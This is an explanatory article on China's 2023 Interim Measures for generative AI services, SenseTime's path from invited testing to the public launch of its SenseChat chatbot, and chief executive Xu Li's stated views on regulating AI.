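# Xu Li, SenseChat and China's 2023 rules for generative AI

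## What China required before a chatbot could open to the public

Xu Li is chairman and chief executive of SenseTime, a Chinese artificial intelligence company that built its early business on face recognition and other image analysis. On 10 April 2023 SenseTime launched SenseNova, a family of large AI models that includes the language models behind its chatbot, SenseChat. The company opened SenseChat to the public on 31 August 2023, in the first batch of Chinese chatbots to open under new national rules.

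Those rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures). They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or similar content for the public in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads their enforcement. It issued them with six other bodies: the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency), the National Radio and Television Administration, and the ministries of education, of science and technology, of industry and information technology, and of public security. The text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (CAC, 2023), has 24 articles. It was published on 13 July 2023 and took effect on 15 August.

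The Interim Measures are departmental rules, which Chinese ministries and agencies make on their own authority. They rank below the statutes of the National People's Congress, the legislature, and the regulations of the State Council, the cabinet. Agencies can write such rules quickly. This set took three months from public draft to final text, while a statute can take years.

### From the April draft to the July text

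The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023, the day after SenseTime launched SenseNova, and took comments until 10 May. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, compares the draft with the final measures line by line. Most of the changes that matter to chatbot companies favoured them.

The rules' scope narrowed between the draft and the July text, though perhaps by less than many English accounts suggest. In a widely circulated translation, the draft covered research and development as well as public services. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, called that translation misleading because they read the Chinese as requiring a service to the public in every case. The July text settled the point by expressly exempting companies, universities, research institutes and others that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland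 public.

A larger cut came in the article on security assessment. The draft required every generative AI service to apply to the CAC for an assessment before opening to the public. Seven Chinese scholars proposed keeping this duty only for services that can actually shape public opinion or mobilise people. The final text limits the duty in the same way and omits the words "before providing services to the public".

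The draft required providers to guarantee that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse. Developers train on the open internet and on synthetic data, and Sun and Zeng reported that industry representatives and lawyers doubted anyone could meet such a standard. Article 7 now requires "effective measures" to improve the same four qualities. The duty on output softened in the same way. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, while Article 4 requires effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make it more accurate and reliable.

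The draft also included a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for violations that no statute already punished. Article 21 of the final rules drops the fine. In those cases, regulators can now warn a provider, criticise it publicly, order it to correct the fault and, if it refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. Penalties under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law still apply. The drafters also removed a three-month deadline for retraining a model after it produced banned content, a requirement that users prove their identity, and a ban on profiling users from what they type.

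### What a provider must do

The duties fall on the "provider", which Article 22 defines as any organisation or individual that uses generative AI to offer a service. This includes services offered through a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call the model.

Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold "socialist core values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. They may not generate content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the country's image or promotes separatism. The article also prohibits terrorist and extremist content, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and false and harmful information. Providers must also prevent discrimination when they choose data and design models, and respect intellectual property, privacy and reputation.

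Article 9 makes the provider responsible, as the producer, for content that breaks these limits. A chatbot company therefore can't treat an illegal answer as something its user published on a neutral platform.

Article 7 requires providers to use training data and base models from lawful sources. They may not infringe intellectual property and need consent, or another legal ground, to use personal information. Where people annotate the data by hand, Article 8 also requires written annotation rules, training for the annotators and spot checks of their work. Article 12 requires providers to label AI-generated images and videos under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which the CAC and two ministries issued in November 2022 to regulate synthetic media.

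Article 14 requires a provider that finds illegal content to promptly stop generating it, stop transmitting it or remove it, correct the fault by measures such as retraining the model, and report to the authorities. If a user uses the service to break the law, the provider must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report the violation. Under Article 19, inspectors can ask about the source, size and type of the training data, how annotators labelled it and how the algorithm works.

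Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm before opening a chatbot that has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The Measures do not define the phrase. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, two Han Kun lawyers, Xie and Zhao (2023), looked to a 2018 regulation whose examples include forums, chat rooms, short video and live streaming. Based on their experience with regulators, they advised reading the phrase broadly, so that a service open to unspecified users, or one with comment and posting functions, may well qualify.

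The 2018 regulation requires providers to assess themselves and take responsibility for the result. According to Xie and Zhao, the assessment was substantial in practice and covered staffing, internal rules, data security, account management and the review of each kind of content. When they wrote in August 2023, no regulator had issued detailed criteria for generative AI. A national standards committee issued them in February 2024. A product could also face separate assessments by the police and the industry ministry.

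### Filing, registration, approval and licence

English-language reports use these four words almost interchangeably. In Chinese law they are different things.

| Word | Chinese term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | 备案 | The provider submits information about its algorithm or service. The regulator checks the papers, may ask for corrections, and publishes the entries it accepts. |
| Registration | 登记 | A lighter procedure at a local CAC office, for an app that directly calls a model already on file. |
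| Approval | None in the Interim Measures | The usual press word for an accepted filing. |
| Licence | 行政许可 | A formal permit that a statute or State Council regulation demands for an activity. Under Article 23 a provider must obtain one wherever such a law requires it. |

Older English texts often translate 备案 as "registration", which can be confused with the newer procedure for apps. Article 17 mentions only the filing of algorithms, but the CAC now keeps a list of filed generative AI *services* and cites the Interim Measures as its basis.

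As written, the filing requirement appears to let a provider open its service first and notify the regulator afterward, since Article 17 does not require it to wait for an answer. The article borrows its filing procedure from the rules on recommendation algorithms, which give a provider ten working days after it starts a service to submit its details and give the regulator thirty working days to process them. The provider fills in a three-part online form covering the company, the algorithm and the product, and attaches a self-assessment of the algorithm's security.

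In practice companies had good reason to wait. Xie and Zhao found that an algorithm filing usually took two to three months, because officials sent papers back for correction, and that the CAC released its lists of accepted filings in batches. A company that launched first would have risked a suspension order under Article 21 during those months. Companies also needed app stores to carry their products. On 31 July 2023 a leading app store operator announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT, telling developers that they lacked the licence needed to operate in China. The episode shows a private company shutting out products over missing paperwork before any regulator had publicly ruled on them. It is not direct evidence about filings, because the operator cited the Deep Synthesis Provisions and the industry ministry, and the Interim Measures were not yet in force.

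"Approval" is the wrong legal term for filing but a fair description of its effect. The clearest evidence is the regulators' later wording. In 网信北京's *北京市生成式人工智能服务已登记信息公告（2026年11月19日）* (2026), Beijing's internet regulator describes registration, the lighter procedure, as the one under which apps are "allowed" to go online. If registration works as permission, filing is unlikely to be mere notice. The CAC also requires apps already online to display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number, which makes a service without a number easy to spot. SenseTime opened SenseChat to everyone only when the first batch of filings came through.

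### Who counts as "the public"

All of these duties apply only to services offered to the public, but neither the draft nor the final text defines "the public". Four cases show how much the term can cover.

Suppose a bank gives its employees an assistant for drafting memos. Nobody outside the bank can use it, so the exemption in Article 2 applies and the bank has no obligations under the Interim Measures, though it may have some under banking and data law. If the bank then puts the same assistant on its website to answer customers, the exemption probably no longer applies. Xie and Zhao give customer service as their example of a product sold to a business that still reaches the public.

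A free chatbot app clearly counts as public, since anyone can download it and Article 2 doesn't distinguish between free and paid services. Calling the app a trial may not exempt it, since Xie and Zhao warned that a test version with enough users could already count as public. That warning mattered to companies that, like SenseTime, began with invited testers.

In 2023, a small company whose travel app sent users' questions to another firm's filed model would have looked like a full provider, because it was serving the public. Regulators have since given such apps a lighter route, in which the app maker registers with the local CAC office and relies on the model's existing filing. This route is only for apps that call the filed model directly, so a company that first retrains the model can't rely on it.

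The rules are hardest to apply to model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that only posts weights for download runs no service and generates nothing for anyone. Sun and Zeng listed this as an open question under the draft, and the final text does not mention it. The more natural reading of Article 2 is that publishing weights alone falls outside the rules, and that whoever downloads them and runs a public chatbot becomes the provider. However, the Deep Synthesis Provisions extend the filing requirement to companies that give technical support to a synthetic media service, which might cover some publishers of weights. The downloader may also be unable to explain the training data to an inspector, because many developers release models without fully disclosing what they trained them on.

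### The rules in late 2026

The Interim Measures remain in force, and the CAC still files services under them. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), dated 20 November, reports that 1,245 services had completed filing by 31 October, 133 of them in the previous two months, and that local offices had registered 955 apps. The CAC and three other bodies issued the Labelling Measures in March 2025 through *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), and they took effect that September. They cover text, audio, pictures and video, and distinguish labels that users can plainly perceive from hidden ones in the file's data. Providers must submit their labelling materials when they file, and app stores must check those materials before listing an app. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. The Library of Congress's *China* (2026) reports that it adds an article affirming state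 support for AI and raises fines for breaches of cybersecurity duties. Article 21 of the Interim Measures refers violations to that law among others, so the higher fines can apply to chatbot providers even though the drafters dropped the Measures' own fines in 2023.

China still has no comprehensive AI statute. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards one, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). The effort had stalled by October 2025, in the judgement of Caixin Global's *China amends cybersecurity law to add first ever AI clause* (2025), and Beijing seemed to prefer a more flexible set of separate rules. On 3 November 2026, however, an official of the planning agency promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the pledge and noted that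 no such national law yet existed. On 6 November the legislature's standing committee ended a session with several new laws, but Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists none on AI.

Meanwhile, Outlook magazine's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) reports that Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen all have AI bills before their local legislatures, and that some of the local drafts restate providers' duties to block illegal output. In an interview published as China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin favoured turning the rules on algorithm filing and security assessment into higher-level legislation "when appropriate", within a programme of three to five years.

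## How SenseChat went from invited testing to public launch

Xu Li presented SenseChat at the SenseNova launch on 10 April 2023. TechNode reported that he had it tell stories, write code and give medical advice live. SenseTime's launch release, carried by sme.gig.hk (2023), also describes demonstrations of long conversations and a programming assistant. SenseTime had built and shown its chatbot before the CAC published its draft rules the next day.

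Ordinary users couldn't try SenseChat yet, because SenseTime gave access only to government and corporate clients, who could call the SenseNova models through an API. Baidu, China's largest search company, had instead begun invite-only testing of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March. SenseTime's choice carried less regulatory risk. According to Daily Sabah's *China's Baidu, others make ChatGPT-like bots publicly available*, companies could run only small public tests before the new rules, but needed no prior approval for products aimed at businesses.

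SenseTime announced SenseChat 2.0 on 7 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It accepted longer inputs and came in several sizes, so customers could run it on phones as well as in data centres. In SenseTime's press release for the event, Xu talked about industrial demand and making large models cheaper for customers. That month the company still described the whole SenseNova family as being in "invited testing" (邀约测试).

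The Interim Measures took effect on 15 August, and news of the first acceptances broke late on 30 August. Baidu put Ernie Bot in app stores at about 11 p.m. and SenseTime soon followed, according to KrASIA's *Baidu's Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* (2023). On 31 August SenseTime opened SenseChat for public registration, and a spokesperson told Reuters it was "fully available to serve all users". Jiang reported in *Baidu, SenseTime open AI chatbots to the public* that SenseTime, Baidu and two start-ups, Zhipu AI and Baichuan, had dropped the "invite-only" or "beta testing" labels from their chatbots.

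The first acceptances came only about two weeks after the rules took effect on 15 August. Even an ordinary algorithm filing usually took longer, so officials had probably started reviewing these models well before that date.

### What SenseTime says it tested

SenseTime described its testing in *日日新，思无邪*, a July 2023 white paper on the ethics of its large models, published with a research centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Two SenseTime employees, Hu Zhengkun and Tian Feng, wrote it, and Xu was one of nine people on the editorial committee, so it is a company document rather than his own statement. It cites the CAC's April draft but not the final Measures, which suggests the tests took place before the final text came out.

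The company tested SenseChat in four areas, using large sets of test questions and people who tried to make the model fail.

To assess accuracy, human raters scored its writing on overall quality, relevance, readability, expertise and how human it sounded. They also looked for factual errors, logical errors and answers that missed the question.

To measure robustness, testers replaced words with synonyms or added irrelevant text or leading hints, then checked whether the answers stayed consistent. A chatbot would do badly if, for example, it recommended a different dose of a medicine when the user wrote "tablet" instead of "pill".

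The safety tests used leading prompts to see how the model handled politically and ethically sensitive subjects. The political subjects are closest to the content bans in Article 4 of the Interim Measures, but SenseTime gave no examples of the prompts and did not say which answers counted as failures. The privacy tests used similar prompts to try to make the model reveal personal information.

SenseTime used the results in further training. It also described controls outside the model itself:

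- **Training data:** Staff approved data sources, and software and human annotators looked for sensitive material. When a model produced sensitive content, the company reused the conditions that had led to it to train its detection software.
- **Filters:** Software and human reviewers checked what users typed and what the products produced.
- **Labels and watermarks:** Visible labels told users that AI had generated or edited the content, and hidden watermarks let the company trace where it came from.

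These controls correspond to duties in the Interim Measures on lawful data, illegal content and labelling. The white paper is good evidence that SenseTime had a testing programme covering the subjects regulators cared about, but much weaker evidence of how well SenseChat performed, because the company published no scores. SenseTime said that SenseNova as a whole handled risks relatively well compared with the main comparable models worldwide, and that for safety reasons it would share the results only with selected parties.

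Keeping the test prompts secret is reasonable because people could use them to get around the filters. Overall failure rates would help an attacker far less, and without them outsiders can't judge the company's claim. SenseTime also didn't say how many questions it put to SenseChat, though it reported having a set of about a million test items for large models. It was more open about its image generator, naming public data sets that other researchers could use to repeat part of the test.

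### SenseChat, SenseNova and InternLM

Accounts of the first batch name SenseTime's entry differently. SenseTime's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2023* lists the SenseNova large model as one of eight "initially registered" under the Interim Measures. Pandaily's *China Approves the First Batch of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* also lists SenseNova, by its Chinese name "RiRiXin", but Yicai Global's *Baidu, SenseTime, ByteDance Among First Eight to Open Public Access to LLMs* lists SenseChat.

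SenseChat was the SenseNova product that the public could now use. The SenseNova family also included image, video and 3D generators, but SenseTime did not say in its announcement that the August filing covered them. The announcement therefore does not establish that regulators cleared everything sold under the SenseNova name. SenseTime later made many more filings, and Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 19 entries linked to the company in the CAC's two registers of generative AI by April 2025.

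SenseChat is built on a language model called InternLM, which SenseTime developed with several Chinese research institutions, including the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. SenseTime used about 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for its language model research. In its interim results of 28 August 2023, the company dated the first InternLM to June. That model had 104 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and was trained on 1.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). SenseTime built SenseChat 2.0 on it. In August the company finished training a larger version, InternLM-123B, with 123 billion parameters.

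The Shanghai laboratory also appears in the first batch under its own name, with a model family called Intern (书生), which KrASIA lists as including InternLM. Two of the eight entries therefore share some technology, although separate organisations filed them and were responsible for their own services.

It is less clear which version of SenseChat the public got on 31 August. KrASIA called version 2.0 the latest, but SenseTime's annual results date both SenseNova 2.0 and 3.0 to July and August. *SenseTime's large language model service open for registration* (Ma, 2023) named InternLM-123B as the newest version of the underlying model. If the public version ran on InternLM-123B, the tests in the July white paper covered its predecessor. SenseTime had promised to keep testing as the models developed, but the white paper predates any August results.

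### Eight models or eleven

Most of the detailed reports count eight models in the first batch, as SenseTime does. Pandaily names them all:

| Organisation | Model | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | ERNIE Bot | Beijing |
| ByteDance | Yunque | Beijing |
| Zhipu AI | GLM | Beijing |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zidong Taichu | Beijing |
| Baichuan | Baichuan | Beijing |
| SenseTime | SenseNova | Shanghai |
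| MiniMax | ABAB | Shanghai |
| Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | Intern | Shanghai |

All three Shanghai entries had links to SenseTime. The laboratory was SenseTime's partner on InternLM, and MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, had been a SenseTime vice president.

Other outlets counted eleven approved models. Jiemian News' *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations* stated the number as fact, while Global Times' *China approves first batch of AI language models* (2023) wrote that eleven models had "reportedly" obtained approval. Neither article named them all. DIGITIMES's *China greenlights first batch of 11 LLMs* included Tencent and Huawei in the group. According to Fan's *AI-powered LLMs now open to public* (2023), the voice-technology company iFlytek said it was also among the first to complete its filing.

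Adding Tencent, Huawei and iFlytek to the eight gives eleven. The shorter list may have left them out because of where they are based. All eight companies on it came from Beijing or Shanghai, while Tencent and Huawei have their headquarters in Shenzhen and iFlytek has its in Hefei. Alibaba's cloud division, which was still waiting to launch its own chatbot, expected "relevant local departments" to release the list, so a reporter may have had only the names from Beijing and Shanghai.

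This explanation fits the numbers but is a reconstruction. Pandaily stated that iFlytek was not in the first batch. A broker's note, Yicai Global's *Zheshang Securities* (2023), described iFlytek as one of several companies due to follow the eight, with a public launch planned for 1 September. Eight is the safer figure because it comes with a full list of names and SenseTime still used it in its annual results.

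The CAC did little to clear up the confusion at the time. Bloomberg's *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (2023) relied on company statements and unnamed people familiar with the decision, and the CAC did not answer Bloomberg's request for comment. The CAC published a list on 1 September, but Digital Policy Alert's *Published Second CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* shows that it belonged to the older register for synthetic media and was not a list of the first batch.

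Some accepted models were also not ready for the public. Bloomberg reported that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had won approval for Zidong Taichu but had not yet launched the service.

### What acceptance involved

Acceptance allowed SenseTime to offer SenseChat to anyone in mainland China. An entry in the older register had not been enough. According to KrASIA, the CAC's June list of 41 synthetic media algorithms already included Ernie Bot, but Baidu kept a waiting list for it until the end of August.

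The best account of the newer procedure is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, who interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. The lawyers described the older algorithm filing as largely a formality. For a public chatbot, the company also had to submit its internal test results and create test accounts so that officials could try the model before launch. If the officials disliked its answers, the company adjusted the model and they tested it again, sometimes over several rounds.

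The interviews took place between April and June 2024, and the lawyers stressed that the procedure kept changing. SenseTime went through it almost a year earlier, before the February 2024 standard set detailed criteria. Officials probably tested SenseChat directly, but the interviews can't establish how or in how many rounds.

The lawyers agreed that the tests focused on content security, or whether a model produced text that the authorities prohibit. A chatbot could do well on such tests and still make mistakes in arithmetic or medicine. Officials may also have checked for those mistakes, but the CAC has not disclosed what the tests cover. SenseTime's claims about capability came from its own testing. For example, it said that InternLM-123B beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on 12 tests, but nothing in the reports of the acceptance suggests that regulators endorsed the comparison.

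The public record also contains too little detail to count as a safety finding. According to DataGuidance, the list that the CAC released in April 2024 gave each model's name, the organisation that filed it, its territory and its registration number. Trivium China's data set, which includes everything the CAC had released about each tool by April 2025, adds details such as the approval date and a short description, but no test results.

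Local announcements can be just as brief. TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026) covered the Shanghai regulator's August additions and noted that the source did not disclose the services' names or functions. Regulators also do not publish unsuccessful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always change its model and try again. SenseChat's place in the first batch shows that officials were eventually satisfied with it, but not whether it met their requirements on the first attempt.

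## What Xu Li has said about regulating AI

Xu Li made his clearest statements on regulation before SenseTime had a chatbot, when he was discussing face recognition and China's technology industry in general. SenseTime has published far more on the subject than Xu has said, mostly in white papers and annual reports. Neither his remarks nor the company's documents contain a judgement on the final Interim Measures, so his view of them has to be inferred.

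### Face recognition in 2019

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first US city to ban its police and other agencies from using face recognition. Dai's *Cities should regulate facial recognition instead of banning it* quotes Xu's response on the sidelines of a company event in Beijing: "Governments should craft regulations, instead of restricting use." He wanted standard guidelines on when people could use an emerging technology. He called new rules "crucial" to the wider adoption of face recognition and expected the San Francisco ban to be an "exception".

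This is the best attributed of Xu's statements, because a named reporter quoted him directly. His position also suited SenseTime, which sold face recognition, because a ban would close a market while clear rules might reassure hesitant customers. It was closer to San Francisco's position than the headline suggests, since guidelines can forbid particular uses and the city's ban covered only its own agencies.

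### "Timely, interactive regulation" in 2021

Xu gave a fuller argument to Bloomberg in early December 2021, a few weeks before SenseTime's shares began trading in Hong Kong. The company's August filing had told investors that China's tightening technology regulation was a key risk, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China’s SenseTime eyes HK IPO despite tech regulations, US blacklist* (2021). When Bloomberg's interviewer mentioned "a year of regulation" in online gaming and tutoring, Xu replied that "timely, interactive regulation" would benefit emerging industries, especially fast-growing ones. The question was about a broad crackdown on technology companies, and chatbots didn't come up.

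The exact wording is uncertain. It comes from *SenseTime CEO on IPO, Regulations* (2021), a transcript on CEOInterviews.ai, which uses AI to compile interviews with executives. The site carries the interview twice, once under Xu Li's name and once under that of Xu Bing, another SenseTime co-founder. The Bloomberg caption on both pages names "CEO Xu Li" as the speaker, so the credit to Xu Bing is almost certainly a mistake. The site's *Bing Xu* profile also lists a talk by a GPU engineer of the same name, which suggests the site's software mixes up people with similar names.

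The two transcripts also differ slightly, as only the version credited to Xu Bing ends with an exchange about buying components overseas. In both, Xu says regulation needs two parts, but neither transcript records what they are. A separate quotation page, *Li Xu on regulatory design*, gives them as "agility" and "immediacy". Agility means regulators adjust the content and strictness of rules as their understanding develops. Immediacy means companies keep talking to academics and regulators as the technology changes.

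The idea itself is better documented, because SenseTime later printed a similar statement under Xu's name in its 2022 white paper on AI governance, *“平衡发展”的人工智能治理白皮书*. He says there that AI's development and its governance should proceed in parallel. He argues that governing AI too early may hold it back, while doing so too late may have disastrous consequences and cost more. Staff may have drafted the statement, but Xu sat on the editorial committee and presumably accepted it.

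### Little from Xu on the chatbot rules

Xu does not appear to have commented publicly on the Interim Measures, either when the CAC published them or when SenseChat opened under them, though he had obvious occasions to do so. In the interim results that SenseTime (2023) announced three days before the launch, he talked about technological breakthroughs and a 670.4% rise in revenue from generative AI. His eight-page chairman's statement in SenseTime's *Interim Report 2023* (2023) does not mention the Measures. SenseTime (2023) also quoted his remarks at a Hong Kong forum that November on the industries that AI was changing. He may have discussed the rules in remarks that were not published.

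Xu came closest to discussing regulation in a letter he signed for SenseTime's *Sustainability Report 2023*. He wrote that SenseTime attached great importance to the "content security" of AI-generated material and used "multiple audits" to keep it "clean and healthy". He thus acknowledged one of SenseChat's main legal duties, to keep out prohibited content, but did not discuss whether the duty was a good one.

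Xu spoke about rules again in July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said that technology is neither good nor bad in itself, but that the rules built on it determine what good products companies make. The remark appears in CCTV Finance's *中国企业投身AI普惠徐立谈让所有人都能用上AI* (2026), in a passage about making AI cheap enough for everyone. Xu could have meant laws, technical standards or a company's own policies, so the remark is weak evidence of his views on state regulation.

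People other than Xu Li usually speak for SenseTime on AI ethics. Zhang Wang, the vice-president who chairs its ethics committee, signed the introduction to its December 2025 governance brochure. He described governance as part of the company's strategy and daily operations, not merely an added constraint.

### What SenseTime proposed in 2023

SenseTime's most detailed policy proposals are in the July 2023 white paper that also described the SenseChat tests. Hu Zhengkun and Tian Feng, who wrote the paper, described the CAC's April draft as an effort to respond promptly to the risks of generative AI. Later they expressed appreciation "in principle" for the steps that governments and others around the world had taken or planned. That is mild approval of rule-making in general, not an endorsement of the draft's terms.

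They mainly asked for "dynamic balance" (动态平衡) between developing AI and governing it. In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute had published an open letter warning of an out-of-control race between AI laboratories. Hu and Tian described governments as racing too. They argued that each technical breakthrough of the previous decade had led to a surge in policy-making. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. By that October, the EU had a draft report on civil law for robots, five American companies had launched a partnership on AI principles, and the White House had published a report on AI's future. Hu and Tian considered this competition broadly healthy so far, but warned that either side could lose control of it.

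They made four proposals. Governments should start with risks already observed, and set clear minimum requirements on privacy, intellectual property, competition and basic model safety. Companies and researchers should invest in governance tools, such as methods for reducing bias or preventing model theft. Regulators in different countries should agree on a common baseline, which would also make it cheaper to work across borders. The public should learn more about generative AI, and there should be stronger "guidance and supervision" of the media and public opinion to prevent the spread of false information.

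The proposal on tools matched SenseTime's business. The same white paper introduced SenseTrust, the company's set of tools for testing models, detecting deepfakes and watermarking content. Hu and Tian reported that more than ten banks already used its deepfake detection. They also promised to offer governance technology to the industry as a public service.

The focus on observed risks is harder to reconcile with Xu's own warning about disaster. Regulators can learn from early privacy leaks or copyright disputes and limit later ones, but when the first case could be catastrophic, a government that waits to observe the harm will act too late. Hu and Tian cited a call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but their proposals for urgent rules did not address that risk.

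### SenseTime's part in writing standards

In 2021, when Bloomberg asked him about data security, Xu said that SenseTime, as the biggest company in the AI industry, should work with others to set industry standards. The company was already doing so. In the 2022 white paper, it said it took part in China's national information security standards committee and in the IEEE, an international engineering association, and led or co-led several working groups. It also led the national working group on face recognition standards, according to its 2023 sustainability report.

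The 2023 interim report claims more broadly that SenseTime "actively participated" in formulating China's AI standards and regulations. Its example is a guide to AI ethics standards, and it names no regulation. The national information security committee later issued the February 2024 criteria for generative AI. SenseTime's membership shows that it had a regular way to take part in the discussions, but not that it helped write the criteria.

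### The case for revising rules often

Xu argued in 2021 that regulators who act too early, before they understand a technology, can't draw its boundaries correctly. A later example is the requirement in the CAC's April 2023 draft to guarantee that training data was true and accurate, which the final text dropped.

Acting too late causes a different problem, because by then people have invested heavily and changing an industry's direction takes much more effort. Xu may have had in mind cases like tutoring, which the interviewer had just mentioned. In July 2021, after investors had put large sums into the business, China barred companies from making a profit by teaching core school subjects.

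Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects. Xu's answer was that regulators should keep adjusting what they regulate and how strictly, in discussion with companies and academics. His call for discussion rests on the unstated assumption that companies notice important changes before regulators do.

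In its 2021 ethics report, *平衡发展的 AI 伦理观*, SenseTime made the related argument that people need not fully understand a technology before using it. It gave the example of aspirin, which chemists first synthesised in 1897 and which saved many lives before its mechanism became clear in 1971. The example supports learning from use but not light regulation, since medicines regulators now require trials before a drug goes on sale, even when nobody knows exactly how it works.

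Xu didn't explain how regulators could tell, at the time, whether a rule is early or late. When the CAC published its draft in April 2023, ChatGPT was less than five months old and SenseChat had only just appeared. A chatbot company could reasonably have called the draft premature, while a novelist whose books had already been used to train a model could have called it overdue, because they would be considering different harms. The harm from delay that Xu described in 2021 was mainly to industry. His 2022 statement about disastrous consequences is broader, but it doesn't include a way to judge timing either.

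Consultation can also favour the companies that regulators consult. In the 2022 white paper, SenseTime asked for a "relatively relaxed" environment for industry and a larger role for practitioners in making policy. It also complained that some users mistake temporary technical faults for lasting problems of governance, for example by treating a newly installed system's poor recognition as discrimination. But if the system fails mostly on one group of people, the errors affect those people whether or not an update is coming. A regulator who heard only from the seller might never learn that one group was having most of the problems.

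Bringing in academics helps only if they are independent. Xue Lan, who headed an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, sat on the editorial committees of both SenseTime white papers. He was also an independent non-executive director of SenseTime and chaired its corporate governance committee. Holding both roles is not improper, and a company may benefit from having a governance scholar on its board. But a regulator who consulted SenseTime and Xue would be hearing from two connected sources.

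In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) argued that China's recent AI rules, including the Interim Measures, offer the public little protection and do more to enable the industry, by spreading information and coordinating those involved. This could be because companies have too much influence, or equally because the government already wanted a strong AI industry.

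Xu's position deals well with the problem of timing, because regulators who can easily revise a rule don't need to choose the perfect moment for the first version. Yao Xu, a scholar at Fudan University, made a similar case for AI legislation in *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (Southern People Weekly, 2026), under the slogan "moving fast in small steps". Consulting companies is also hard to avoid, because they hold information that regulators need, but regulators should hear from others too. For example, the narrower duty of security assessment in the final Measures matched a proposal from scholars, not companies.

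This answer works well for duties such as labelling, which regulators can tighten after a few months of experience, but it is much less convincing for harms that later amendments can't undo. Frequent revision also requires evidence of how the rules are working. The CAC publishes neither test results nor unsuccessful filings, so people outside the process can't easily judge whether a duty should be stricter or looser.

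### How closely the Interim Measures match Xu's standard

Xu has not applied his standard to the Measures, so this comparison is an inference. The Measures match it fairly well on procedure. Article 3 provides for "inclusive and prudent" supervision that varies with the type and level of service. The word "interim" also suggested further updates, as Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* (2023) pointed out.

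The drafters worked quickly and changed the text a great deal. According to the order that issued the Measures, a CAC meeting approved them on 23 May 2023, thirteen days after public comments closed. The other six bodies also had to agree before publication in July. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), three lawyers at Han Kun, found that the final text incorporated many public comments. They thought the exemption for research greatly reduced the burden on companies developing models, and the exemption for internal use reassured businesses that wanted AI tools for their own staff. Zhang, in *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand*, also noted provisions that encourage cooperation along the AI supply chain.

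More than three years on, the Measures are still in force and still called interim. Regulators have mostly made changes outside the Measures, through the 2024 security criteria, the lighter registration procedure for apps and the 2025 labelling rules. This gives regulators some of the flexibility Xu wanted, but companies now have to follow several documents instead of one.

Xu's standard leaves out the purpose of the rules, especially controlling political content. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* identifies the safety and security of information content as a particular concern of the Measures. The drafters softened other duties between April and July 2023 but kept the bans on political content. Knowing more about language models would not settle whether citizens should be able to read criticism of the government. A censorship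 rule could meet everything Xu asked for in 2021 if it were issued on time, after long discussions with companies, and revised every year.

SenseTime's own documents show that it accepts the system's political controls. The company tested SenseChat on politically sensitive prompts and filtered its output, and its staff called for guidance of public opinion. Xu's personal view is harder to infer. SenseTime needs the CAC to accept its filings, so he has strong reasons not to criticise political controls in public, and his silence is poor evidence that he agrees with them.

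## Whether the rules shaped deployment and competition

Evidence of the Interim Measures' effects comes mainly from SenseTime's accounts and the CAC's counts of filings. Three claims need separate tests: that the rules pushed companies towards business customers, that early acceptance gave the first batch an advantage, and that the rules as a whole helped or slowed Chinese AI.

### Business customers first

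At the SenseNova launch on 10 April 2023, Xu forecast that chatbots in China would spread first among companies that sell to other companies, and later among those that sell to consumers. He gave no regulatory reason. In *Chinese AI firm SenseTime launches ChatGPT rival SenseNova*, Cao and Ren quoted him as saying next that SenseTime had to improve its technology and services to make AI profitable. The CAC published its draft a day later, so he was not responding to its text.

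Xu may still have had regulators in mind. Zhang notes that by February 2023 the authorities had barred Tencent and the payments company Ant Group from building ChatGPT into their platforms. But SenseTime also had commercial reasons to start with business customers. It had sold to companies for years, and its 2023 annual results list that experience among the causes of its growth in generative AI.

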